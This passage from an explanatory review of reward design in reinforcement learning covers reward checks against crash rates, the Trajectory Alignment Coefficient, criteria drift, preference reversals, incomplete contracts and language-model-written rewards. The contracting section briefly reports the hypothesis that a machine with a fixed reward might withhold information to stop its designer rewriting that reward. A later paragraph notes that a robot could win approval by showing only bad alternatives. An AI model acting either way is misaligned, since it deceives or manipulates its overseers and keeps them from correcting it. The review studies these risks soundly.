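| Crashes halfway | 10 | −0.1 − 10 = −10.1 |

The reward ranks the outcomes in the right order, but the gaps between their scores determine how much risk it allows. Compared with never moving, a safe crossing gains 1.8 points and a crash loses 9.1, so driving breaks even at about 5.1 safe crossings per crash (9.1 / 1.8). Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so at break-even the car drives roughly 111 metres per crash, including the half crossing that ends in the crash. A car that crashed every 120 metres would still score higher than one that never moved.

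Changing the assumptions changes this figure, but not enough to make the reward safe. If the car lost nothing by waiting, the break-even distance would be about 260 metres. For the other reward that passed the first test, Knox and colleagues calculated a distance of about 1 km.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported crash rates for US drivers. Drivers aged 50 to 60 go furthest between crashes, and those aged 16 and 17 the least far. To get a crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, they multiplied the rate for that age group by 37, an estimate of how much alcohol raises the risk. US law allows sober teenagers to drive but forbids drunk driving, which gives a very rough idea of how much risk society accepts.

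None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than the drunk teenager. Under the strictest, driving would still score higher than not driving even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager. One of the nine was for a racing video game, so real safety standards don't apply to it. The human figures also leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

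The drunk teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km. For the intersection reward to require even that level of safety, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10. One objection is that a penalty this large would teach an agent that still crashes often never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. In the second case, the small penalty would be a temporary training aid, and the designer could still state the true one.

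Comparisons can also expose a bad way of measuring an outcome. Suppose a taxi's reward is the fraction of the route it covers. A taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi. To weigh different outcomes against each other, they suggest expressing them all in money. Government agencies already do this for some outcomes. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

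### A score for partial agreement

One misordered pair proves that a reward has a fault but doesn't measure how well it matches people's judgements overall. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani and colleagues proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person orders pairs of trajectories, the reward orders the same pairs by their totals, and the coefficient is

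(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's judgement. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. It also works if the person has compared only some of the pairs.

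One of the four outcomes in the paper's example is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. Its total reward is the average weighted by those chances, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

| Outcome | Total under the reward | Rank under the reward | Likely human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of a safe trip, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
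| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The reward's ranking differs from the person's only on whether gambling is better than staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. If the crash penalty were 90 points, the gamble would be worth 0 and tie with staying parked, and the coefficient would be 5 / √(6 × 5), or 0.91. With any larger penalty, the coefficient would be 1.

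A perfect score shows only that the reward ranks the listed outcomes correctly. If a crash loses 100 points, the reward correctly ranks parking above a trip with a 10 percent risk of crashing. But a trip with a 5 percent risk is worth 4.5 points, so the car would still set out even if it would crash on average once in 20 trips. The intersection reward would also score 1 on a list containing a safe crossing, staying still and a crash.

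Some changes to a reward don't affect the coefficient. In tasks that never end, a designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number or add the same constant to each. She can also add the safe form of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell found, as long as the trajectories in each comparison start from the same state or the same mix of states. Over a whole run, the discounted shaping bonuses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is then the same on both sides of the comparison.

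Adding a constant to the reward at each step can change how runs rank when they differ in length, as Knox points out in his slides. If the intersection reward included an extra 0.1 points per step, the car that never moves would get 9 points and the one that crosses safely only 2.8. The coefficient for the three drives would fall from 1 to 0.33.

### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had done research in reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, and most of the rewards came from Booth and colleagues' participants. Each person saw 12 runs ranked by quality, supposedly by an expert. They then compared rewards two at a time and had to choose the one that better matched the expert's preferences.

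Everyone worked under three conditions. In one they saw only the rewards, in another they also saw each reward's coefficient, and in the third they also got a chart of where the rankings differed. The researchers counted a choice as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward ate more than agents trained on the other.

| What participants saw | Successful choices | Average time | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
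|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 11.0 minutes | 3.19 |
| Coefficient added | 93% | 5.6 minutes | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and chart added | 95% | 6.6 minutes | 1.83 |

The improvements in success and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times also exclude the work of ranking the runs. Without the coefficient, 55 percent of participants chose no better than chance, although three people made no mistakes. Most participants liked the version with the chart best, and one explained that it showed which runs the reward had misranked.

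This was an easy test of the coefficient. The researchers, rather than an expert, ranked the runs by the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry, the same measure they used to decide which reward was better. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two such steps out of 200, while those trained on the better one averaged more than 29. The study shows that people find a single number easier to use than four reward values, but it doesn't show that an expert's own ranking would have led them to the right reward.

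Twelve runs may be enough for a fair estimate in this task. Across 54 rewards, coefficients from 12 runs had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200 runs, and coefficients from 25 runs had one of 0.93. However, all the runs used a single layout, with food and water three steps apart. Booth and colleagues had found that some rewards that work at that distance fail when they are nine steps apart.

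### Eight weights for a lunar lander

In January 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reported a harder test with a human judge. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game. One author acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips without seeing any scores. The practitioners watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert wanted.

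After each change to the weights, all participants saw the total their reward gave each run in every pair, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and measured how often the agents touched down with at least one leg on the landing pad.

| Group | Coefficient of the final reward | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Without the coefficient | 0.24 | 0% |
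| | 0.41 | 0% |
| | 0.61 | 0% |
| | 0.64 | 99% |
| | 0.68 | 0% |
| With the coefficient | 0.42 | 0% |
| | 0.62 | 100% |
| | 0.73 | 17% |
| | 0.75 | 60% |
| | 0.76 | 100% |
| | 0.81 | 99% |

The average success rate was 63 percent with the coefficient and 20 percent without it. Average workload was lower with the coefficient, at 2.8 rather than 4.1. The difference in success was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the coefficient can't do harm. With groups this small, one or two people could have changed the result. Participants still had to work hard, changing their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 without it.

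A higher coefficient doesn't guarantee better landings. One reward with a coefficient of 0.68 never led to a landing on the pad, while another with 0.62 always did. If there were no ties, the first reward agreed with the expert on about 84 percent of pairs and the second on about 81 percent. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so a disagreement about fuel counts as much as one about missing the pad. It also doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from the reward. The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, so an agent had no guidance until it happened to land safely.

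### Learning the weights from comparisons

Because tuning by hand took so much work, the researchers also had a computer look for weights that give a high coefficient. The coefficient itself is hard to optimise, since it jumps whenever two trajectories swap places and otherwise stays the same. They replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC, the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

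G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. As α increases, each pair comes closer to counting as a full agreement or disagreement, so the average approaches the coefficient.

Cross-entropy, the usual method, is affected most by the pairs that the reward gets most wrong, while Soft-TAC is barely affected by them. If the reward puts the wrong trajectory ahead by 3 points and α is 1, the gradient with respect to that difference has size 0.95 under cross-entropy and 0.01 under Soft-TAC. The smaller gradient helps when the person pressed the wrong button. The paper proves that, for very large α, random errors don't change which reward is best, provided that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward fits all the correct answers.

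However, a pair that no set of weights can explain may also mean that the reward lacks a feature. According to the paper, some of the preferences Soft-TAC discounts may depend on context that the features don't capture. A designer looking for her own omissions should examine those pairs before the method discounts them.

In Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards that Soft-TAC learned from the 148 comparisons landed on the pad 70 percent of the time, against 50 percent with cross-entropy. This difference could easily be due to chance. Agents trained on the game's own reward succeeded every time. The researchers also learned rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from human ratings collected for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). Agents scored about 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy, while agents trained on the true reward scored 2,540.

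Soft-TAC had a clearer advantage in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. From 1,429 comparisons that favoured shorter lap times, it gave progress along the track a weight of 7, compared with 0.5 under cross-entropy and 1 in the default reward. Agents trained with Soft-TAC's weights had an average lap about 5 seconds faster than with the default reward and 7 seconds faster than with cross-entropy.

### Whose ranking, and of which trajectories

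In the same game, the researchers also learned one reward from comparisons favouring aggressive driving and another from comparisons favouring timid driving. The aggressive reward gave collisions almost no weight, and the timid one penalised them heavily. Each reflected the preferences in its data, so a high coefficient can't show that a reward is safe. Knox and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a pair on which they expected any suitable group of people to agree.

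Most comparisons are less clear-cut. In the Lunar Lander study, when both landers were going to fail, the expert preferred the one that crashed quickly and saved fuel over the one that hovered first. Another judge might have preferred the opposite. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), ten people who knew the game compared racing agents on speed and sportsmanship, and agreed with each other 78.5 percent of the time. Without ties, that rate of agreement gives two people a coefficient of only 0.57, so no reward could match both perfectly. A judge's standards may also shift as she watches more runs.

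Ma and colleagues also tested whether the coefficient could screen rewards before training. Using an AI model that had watched the races as the judge, they checked whether rewards that scored well on its earlier comparisons produced agents it preferred. The coefficient predicted this comfortably better than chance only after about 100 comparisons. Their own design runs had collected at most 40, so they concluded that the screening had probably not helped much.

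More comparisons won't reveal a fault that appears in none of the trajectories. In a traffic simulation used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a reward for high average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway ramp so that slower traffic couldn't join. A designer who collected runs of ordinary driving might get a high coefficient and never see a blocked ramp. The researchers' repair method reduces this risk by training an agent on each corrected reward and asking about its new behaviour. This finds failures that training produces in the simulator, but not those that would occur only in a different environment.

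### Comparisons and inverse reward design

Comparisons can correct mistakes in rewards that inverse reward design would misread, such as P25's reward in Hungry-Thirsty, which kept the agent at the water. The driving rewards raise a different problem, because inverse reward design learns from the best behaviour under a reward, and for most of them that was a safe arrival. The robot could learn that the designer wants the car to arrive, but little about whether she would rather it crashed or stayed parked, which it could learn from a single comparison of the two.

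The two methods can also check each other. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and that trusting the learned one blindly is unacceptable in driving. They suggest applying their checks to learned rewards, including those from inverse reward design.

The posterior used in inverse reward design can represent the uncertainty that remains after the comparisons. In the example with four outcomes, every crash penalty above 90 points gives a coefficient of 1. A designer who stopped at 100 would get a car that drives even when one trip in 20 ends in a crash. A robot could instead treat her ranking as evidence, as in Jeon and colleagues' model, and keep much larger penalties in its posterior. If the largest were 100,000 points and the robot planned for the worst case, it would stay parked until the risk of a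 crash fell below about one in 10,000 trips. To let it drive sooner, the designer would have to say how she ranks smaller risks.

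## People who settle their standards while judging results

Researchers told most participants in the studies so far what to aim for. Ratner and colleagues showed their participants the target path, Booth and colleagues gave theirs a measure of success, and the practitioners who tried the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient worked from someone else's ranking. These studies test how well people express a goal, not whether a designer who works for herself has a complete goal to express. The 14 robotics experts in He and Dragan's study followed their own taste in driving, but nobody knew their true rewards, so nobody could tell whether an expert who revised her reward was correcting a mistake or changing her mind.

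The difference matters because inverse reward design assumes that the true reward stays the same while the designer writes, tests and revises.

### Grading a language model's answers

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people work out their own standards. All nine had built software on large language models. A model had listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets, and the participants had up to 40 minutes to create automatic tests to separate its good answers from its bad ones.

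They used a tool called EvalGen. A language model first suggests criteria, such as a limit on length, and the user edits the list. The model then writes several candidate tests for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions for another language model. Meanwhile, the user grades answers as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the test that best matches her grades, meaning the test rejects many of the answers she called bad and few of those she called good.

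The criteria resemble a written reward, and the grades resemble the comparisons in the previous section. If the user had a fixed standard, both would express it. But participants needed criteria to grade answers, and they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people, for example, first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they required only that most of the items be proper nouns.

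Participants could share a criterion but interpret it differently. All of them wanted to keep hashtags out of the answers. P5 meant that the model shouldn't list Nike at all if the tweet contained "#Nike", a rule P5 worked out only after grading several answers. P9 wanted Nike on the list without the hash sign. Both got the same test, which looked for the hash sign and matched P9's grades but not P5's. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said P7, who was also unsure about hashtags.

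The grades didn't always reflect what people thought, either. One participant, P8, twice gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether the final tests matched their grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.8.

### Forgetting a criterion and changing one

The two kinds of drift have different consequences for inverse reward design. Someone who adds a criterion may have cared about it all along, like the Alice who forgot to penalise overnight flights. A fixed true reward can describe what she wants, and the robot only has to help her notice what she left out.

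The proper-noun rule is harder to describe this way. Suppose a robot thinks the strict and lenient versions are equally likely to be the person's standard, and assumes that each grade follows her standard 88 percent of the time. She calls three answers bad, each with two proper nouns among its three items. Later she calls three more like them good. Under either version, three of her six grades are mistakes, so the robot still gives each version a 50 percent probability. If it had used only the last three grades, it would have been 99.7 percent sure of the lenient version, which she now holds.

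Ignoring old grades would be a mistake if she had become tired or careless. The robot therefore needs to model why her standard changed as well as her errors. She may have realised that the strict rule had never suited her purpose, or lowered her expectations to fit a mediocre model. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the answers they saw. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read students' work, and to courts that refine a rule as new cases arrive. But their evidence covers less than an hour per person. Most participants also kept the task and instructions they were given, so they had little at stake. People working on their own product might have started with firmer standards, or revised them more.

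The researchers' test of EvalGen's algorithm depended on settled standards. Two of the researchers graded 184 answers from two other tasks, and their grades counted as the truth. For product descriptions, four tests based on criteria a person had approved caught 73 percent of the bad answers, while nine tests from a fully automatic system caught 49 percent. For medical records, both systems caught 33 percent. These percentages would have been different if the graders had changed their standards halfway through.

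Some newer tools are built on the assumption that users will discover their criteria as they go. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes one, Attune, which looks for what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from outputs with other scores.

### The same idea, rated three weeks later

A larger study measured how far people agree with their own earlier judgements. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas in their own fields in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh was the same both times, which the participants didn't know in advance.

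The two ratings of the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave it the same score twice. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's two scores would have to differ by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that her opinion had changed. Reliability was about 0.6 for originality and below 0.3 for clarity.

Much of what Zhang and colleagues describe as drift could be random variation. The average score rose by 0.44 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Random mistakes around a fixed standard, as in inverse reward design, might therefore explain the ratings about as well as a moving standard would.

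The researchers also estimated how much weight participants gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities when judging an idea overall, and found no significant change between the rounds. This result is more encouraging for inverse reward design, which tries to infer such weights, because a person's weights may be steadier than her scores. However, the estimates pool all 63 people, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

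The study also tested what happens when a system learns from a single round of ratings. After the first round, the researchers adjusted the AI system to match the participants' scores and used it to choose the ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. But the repeated idea's score rose by more than that, and when the researchers subtracted each person's change on it, the new ideas' gain became −0.16. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the adjustment may still have helped. The result is a good reason to include a repeated item in such tests, but weaker evidence that the improvement wasn't real.

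People can also revise a judgement because they have learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated answers from language models and rated them again about 44 hours later. The clearest shift was in how much they trusted the answers. Some changed their minds after running the code a model gave them or trying its advice. These people may have judged by the same standard both times but had better information the second time.

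An apparent change of mind may also be part of a search. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) presents a system that helps users find out what they want during a conversation. Users who appeared to reverse a preference were looking through options the system had offered them. A robot that treated each option they looked at as a considered choice would learn the wrong preferences.

### A person who is still learning what she likes

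*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models mathematically how a robot can help someone who is still finding out what she likes. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, that give rewards at unknown rates. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm and the robot decides which one to pull. She sees the arm it pulled and the reward, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

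If the person already knew the payoffs and made only occasional random mistakes, the robot could pull the arm she had suggested most often, and after a limited number of errors it would always choose correctly. Chan and colleagues prove that the same rule can fail forever if she is still learning the payoffs, even when she always suggests the arm that has paid best so far.

Suppose she has lunch at one of two cafés. She knows the old one is worth 0.5 to her. The new one is worth 1 on a good day and 0 on a bad day, and 80 percent of its days are good, so it is worth 0.8 on average. She tries the new café first. If she arrives on a bad day, her average for it is 0, and she suggests the old one from then on. The robot has seen her suggest each café once and, if it breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion, takes her to the old one. Every later suggestion makes the robot more certain that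 she prefers the old café, although she has tried the new one only once. This happens at least one time in five, and each lunch is then worth 0.3 less to her on average.

A robot designed to account for her learning can avoid this, even though it never observes the payoffs. It occasionally takes her to each café regardless of what she suggests, so that she sees enough payoffs from each, and it does this less often over time. Otherwise, it follows her most frequent suggestion. Her average for the new café approaches 0.8, and she begins to ask for it. Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy works for anyone who most often suggests the option with the best average so far.

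They also ran simulations with four arms over 50 rounds, in which each pull gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the person's total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot models her learning correctly | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
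| Chooses each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that could still turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that each learner already knew what she liked, four of the five did worse than with no help. With the correct model, every learner benefited except the last, who had little to gain from a robot whose own strategy was only approximately optimal.

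The person who stays after a win and switches after a loss learns poorly alone, because she abandons good arms after a single loss. But the robot can infer from each of her suggestions whether the last pull won. With the robot's help, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. How much a robot can help therefore depends on how clearly a person reacts to results, and a person who chooses better alone isn't always easier to help.

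The robot also needs a roughly correct model of how she learns. Help designed for the first type of learner in the table also benefited the next three types. But learners of the first type benefited only when the robot modelled them correctly.

All of these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues point out that their strategies are much simpler than a real person's. The lesson still applies to reward design. A designer who writes a reward, watches the robot and then writes another has learned something in between, so her first reward is weaker evidence of what she wants than her last. But the methods that combine several rewards assume she already knew what she wanted when she wrote each one.

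### Preferences that depend on the question

The person in the bandit problem doesn't know what the new café is worth to her, but it has a definite value that she can discover. Some psychologists make the stronger claim that people often construct a preference when someone asks about it. On this view, there may be no earlier preference for a robot to infer, and different ways of asking can lead to different answers.

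The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people gambled with their own money (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). Players first chose one bet from each pair, where both bets were worth the same on average. In one pair, worth 7 chips on average, the safer bet had 10 chances in 12 of winning 9 chips and otherwise lost 3. The riskier bet had 3 chances in 12 of winning 91 chips and otherwise lost 21. Later, players saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it, under rules that made it best to answer honestly.

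| Bet the player chose | Times chosen | Times the player put a higher price on the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 229 | 185 (81%) |
| Riskier | 255 | 230 (90%) |

Players who chose the safer bet usually set a higher price on the bet they had turned down. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher, happened only 25 times. Random mistakes around a fixed preference are unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

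Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down, usually by too little. That amount influences them less when they choose between two bets. The reversal also appeared with bets that lost money on average, which makes it harder to explain the high prices by a habit of bargaining or a wish to keep the bets and play them. Players who had chosen the riskier of two losing bets offered more to get rid of it than the safer one 76 percent of the time, although a wish to keep playing would have had the opposite effect.

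Answering carefully reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In an earlier paper, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 students about imaginary bets. Those who chose the safer bet priced the other one higher 83 percent of the time. In a stricter version, where 14 students played similar bets for real money, answered every question three times and heard their earlier answers before giving the final one, the rate was still 56 percent.

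An interview with one student shows that a person can be content with answers that contradict each other. All three times he was asked, he chose a nearly certain win of 400 points over a smaller chance of winning 1,600. Yet he priced the first bet at 400 points each time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked whether he was satisfied with his prices and his choices, he said yes.

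These results don't by themselves prove that people lack preferences. In 1972, Lichtenstein and Slovic said the pricing strategy does an injustice to a person's underlying values, which implies that the person has some. A robot that therefore treated prices as a biased measurement and relied on choices would have to assume that choices are unbiased, because nothing in the data shows it. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with prices and choices in place of two planners.

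*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a machine should treat a preference as evidence about those deeper commitments rather than as the target. On this view, the machine still has something to infer, although a person's values may also leave a question open.

### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with unfinished instructions. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function with a contract between an employer and a worker. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday may have no clause about a hurricane that destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that errors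 in rewards are as routine and unavoidable as gaps in contracts, so researchers should plan for them.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" lists several reasons for gaps in contracts and matches each with a reason for gaps in rewards. Some of the reasons assume the designer knows what she wants, while others allow that she hasn't decided.

| Why a contract has a gap | Counterpart in a reward | Does the designer already have a preference? |
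|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the case | Unforeseen side effects | Often |
| Writing the clause costs too much | Engineering effort | Usually |
| No court could check it | No known method can learn it | Usually |
| The parties expect to know more later | Planned revision of the reward | Often not yet |
| The parties leave the matter to a third party | Someone else completes the reward | Often not yet |

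Inverse reward design suits the first three rows. In the last two, the designer left the gap deliberately, so a machine that filled it with an inferred preference would be making a decision the designer had postponed.

A designer who plans to revise a reward needs a machine that accepts changes. Workers can demand payment before they agree to new terms, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an advanced machine with a fixed reward might also behave strategically, for example by withholding information that would lead its designer to rewrite the reward. A machine that is uncertain about its reward has a reason to accept her corrections, and this is a reason to keep a posterior over rewards even if her preferences are unfinished.

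Contracts also work because the parties don't have to fill every gap themselves. If an employer pays a worker to carry boxes and a vase is in the way, she walks around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows that other people would blame her for breaking one and that a court might make her pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that aligning machines will require a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn. That ability would give a robot a sensible default when its designer has no view.

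They don't propose building a fixed list of norms into the machine, because the right answer varies so much. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, perhaps nobody will care about the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred. Communities can also be as undecided as individuals, especially about technology that is new to them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same comparison to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible answer to every possible input.

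### When a word in the goal comes apart

Sometimes the goal depends on a concept that stops working in a new situation, which Armstrong calls model splintering. Honour is a historical example. The word once covered integrity, reputation, noble rank and chastity, and in some societies these seemed to be a single thing. Someone told to defend a family's honour today would have to decide which of them counts.

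The designer from the introduction has a similar problem if her robot comes to a garden with artificial turf. She wrote a penalty of 2 for each square of grass, and in the gardens she knew, all the grass was green and alive. If the robot splits the penalty into *a* for green ground and *b* for living plants, any split with *a* + *b* = 2 fits those gardens equally well. Artificial turf is green but not alive, so its penalty is *a*, which could be anything from 0 to 2. If the direct route takes four steps, two of them on turf, and the way round takes six, the robot should cross the turf only if *a* is below 1.

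Inverse reward design can represent this, as it did with the two sensors in Lavaland. The spread in the posterior gives the robot a reason to be cautious or to ask.

If the robot asks a designer who has always wanted to protect living plants, she can say so at once, and the robot learns a preference that her reward didn't express in enough detail. But she may never have considered whether she cared about the plants themselves or just the look of the lawn. Her answer is then a decision about how to extend an old rule, and she could reasonably have decided otherwise. She had no earlier answer for more questions to uncover, so she or somebody else needs a way to choose.

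### What she would endorse after seeing the options

Someone could accept all of this and still keep the idea of a true reward by defining it as what the designer would endorse after seeing the options and thinking about them. She doesn't need a view about artificial turf today. The robot's posterior describes its uncertainty about the view she would reach, and the robot asks for her view whenever that would change what it does.

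This is a strong reply. It covers the woman who has tried the new café only once, the participants who added a forgotten criterion, and the people who lost trust in advice that failed.

But the definition picks out a single reward only if her considered answers are stable and don't depend on how the robot asks. The casino results show that the second condition can fail badly. Suppose a robot sees a player put a higher price on the riskier bet, and assumes that such answers are right 88 percent of the time. If it started at even odds, it would now assign an 88 percent probability to the player preferring the riskier bet. But 55 percent of the players who priced that way had chosen the riskier bet, compared with 53 percent of all players. By the robot's calculation, the answer provides about 0.47 bits of information, but it provides about 0.01 bits about what players choose.

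Lichtenstein and Slovic designed these bets to produce reversals, and the two bets in each pair were worth nearly the same, so a player lost little by picking either. Nobody would prefer lava to dirt because of the wording of a question, so a designer's answers may be steady enough in the cases where a mistake would do most harm. However, people can feel strongly about a choice between nearly equal options. In the 1971 study, students rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, from 1 for slightly to 4 for very strongly. The average was 2.9, and it was just as high for choices they later reversed.

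The options a person has seen can also change what she endorses. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule did so after reading one model's answers. If they had read a better model's answers, they might have kept the strict rule, and they might have endorsed either rule after reflection. Any account of what a person endorses "after seeing the options" therefore needs to specify which options she saw and in what order.

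A robot that chooses the options has some influence over the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that when people form preferences by interacting with a system, a high rate of satisfied preferences doesn't show whether the system served them or shaped what they came to want. The robot that kept taking its user back to the new café influenced her too, but by letting her experience something she could judge for herself. A robot that showed its designer only bad alternatives to its own plan could win her approval without teaching her anything.

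A robot can partly check whether a designer's answers are consistent before it relies on them. It can ask again after a few weeks, as Zhang and colleagues did, ask for a price as well as a choice, or change the order of the options. Answers that stay consistent across these checks are reasonable evidence of what the designer would endorse. If her answers conflict, the robot can keep its options open, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend, and show her the conflict. She may then adopt a rule, and her preference is then real enough to follow, even if the robot's question led her to form it.

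## Language models that write rewards

A designer can now have a large language model write the reward. She describes the task in a sentence, the model turns it into a short program that computes the reward, and a learning algorithm uses that program to train the robot. The model may avoid the mistakes that kept agents at the water in Hungry-Thirsty, where experts chose the reward values by hand. But the designer still has to describe the task, and somebody still has to decide whether the trained robot has done what she wanted.

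Having a language model write the reward changes what a robot can learn from it about the designer's aims. If the designer wrote only that a robot arm should press a button, the reward's weights are the language model's prediction of what will train an arm to press buttons. They are evidence of her aims only because the model worked from her sentence and the result passed her test.

### One round of Eureka

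Many of these systems build on Eureka, which researchers introduced in *Eureka* (2023). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one actual round of Eureka on a button-pressing task from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

1. **Propose.** The language model receives the task description and information about the simulator, usually its source code, and writes eight reward functions. It doesn't see the reference reward, which is the one that comes with the benchmark.
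2. **Train.** A learning algorithm trains a separate arm under each reward for a million steps.
3. **Score.** The system measures how often each arm presses the button. The best reward led to success 89 percent of the time, and the worst led to none.
4. **Revise.** Eureka keeps the best reward and discards the other seven. It shows the language model how each term of that reward, such as those for reaching and pressing, changed during training, and the model edits the reward for the next round.

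The same model, given the same sentence, produced both a useless reward and a fairly good one, so the score largely determines what the designer gets. Someone has to define success before the search can start. That is easy when the task is to press a button, which is either pressed or not.

With GPT-4 writing the rewards, *Eureka* matched or beat human-written rewards on every task in one set of simulations and on 15 of 20 in another, which used robot hands. With the older GPT-3.5, it did worse but still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most tasks in the first set. These results are now mainly of historical interest. A more lasting finding is that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones they outperformed.

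*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found something similar with newer models. It measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward, on a scale where 0 means the two have the same optimal behaviour and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On Meta-World, three of the four methods tested had an average distance of about 0.2, so the language model's rewards captured much of the task. But revision didn't bring the rewards any closer to the reference. Over five rounds, the distance grew significantly in 10 of 40 combinations of method and task, and shrank in only one. The rewards closest to the reference also didn't reliably produce the best-performing robots.

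The search therefore finds rewards that train a robot well, much as Singh, Lewis and Barto's search found the thirst penalty. A robot that took the final weights as a list of the designer's values would make the same mistake as one that concluded from the thirst penalty that she cared about water. Inverse reward design is less prone to this mistake because it uses the behaviour a reward produces as evidence of her aims. Even so, the accuracy of its inferences depends on how well the score reflected those aims.

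### Six methods and thirty design choices

Researchers have proposed many variations on this loop but usually tested them on different tasks with different language models. The October 2026 benchmark ran six published methods on the same simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 robots per search.

REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and combines them instead of keeping only the best one, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. CARD, which trains only one reward per round, used about a tenth as much training and did worse, but by less than the researchers expected given the difference in training.

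They also tested 30 design choices one at a time, on nine tasks. Most had no clear benefit, including adding advice on reward engineering to the model's instructions. Four clearly helped:

- using the version of the trained robot that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by how often the robot succeeded at the task
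- including the last four turns of the conversation when asking for a new reward

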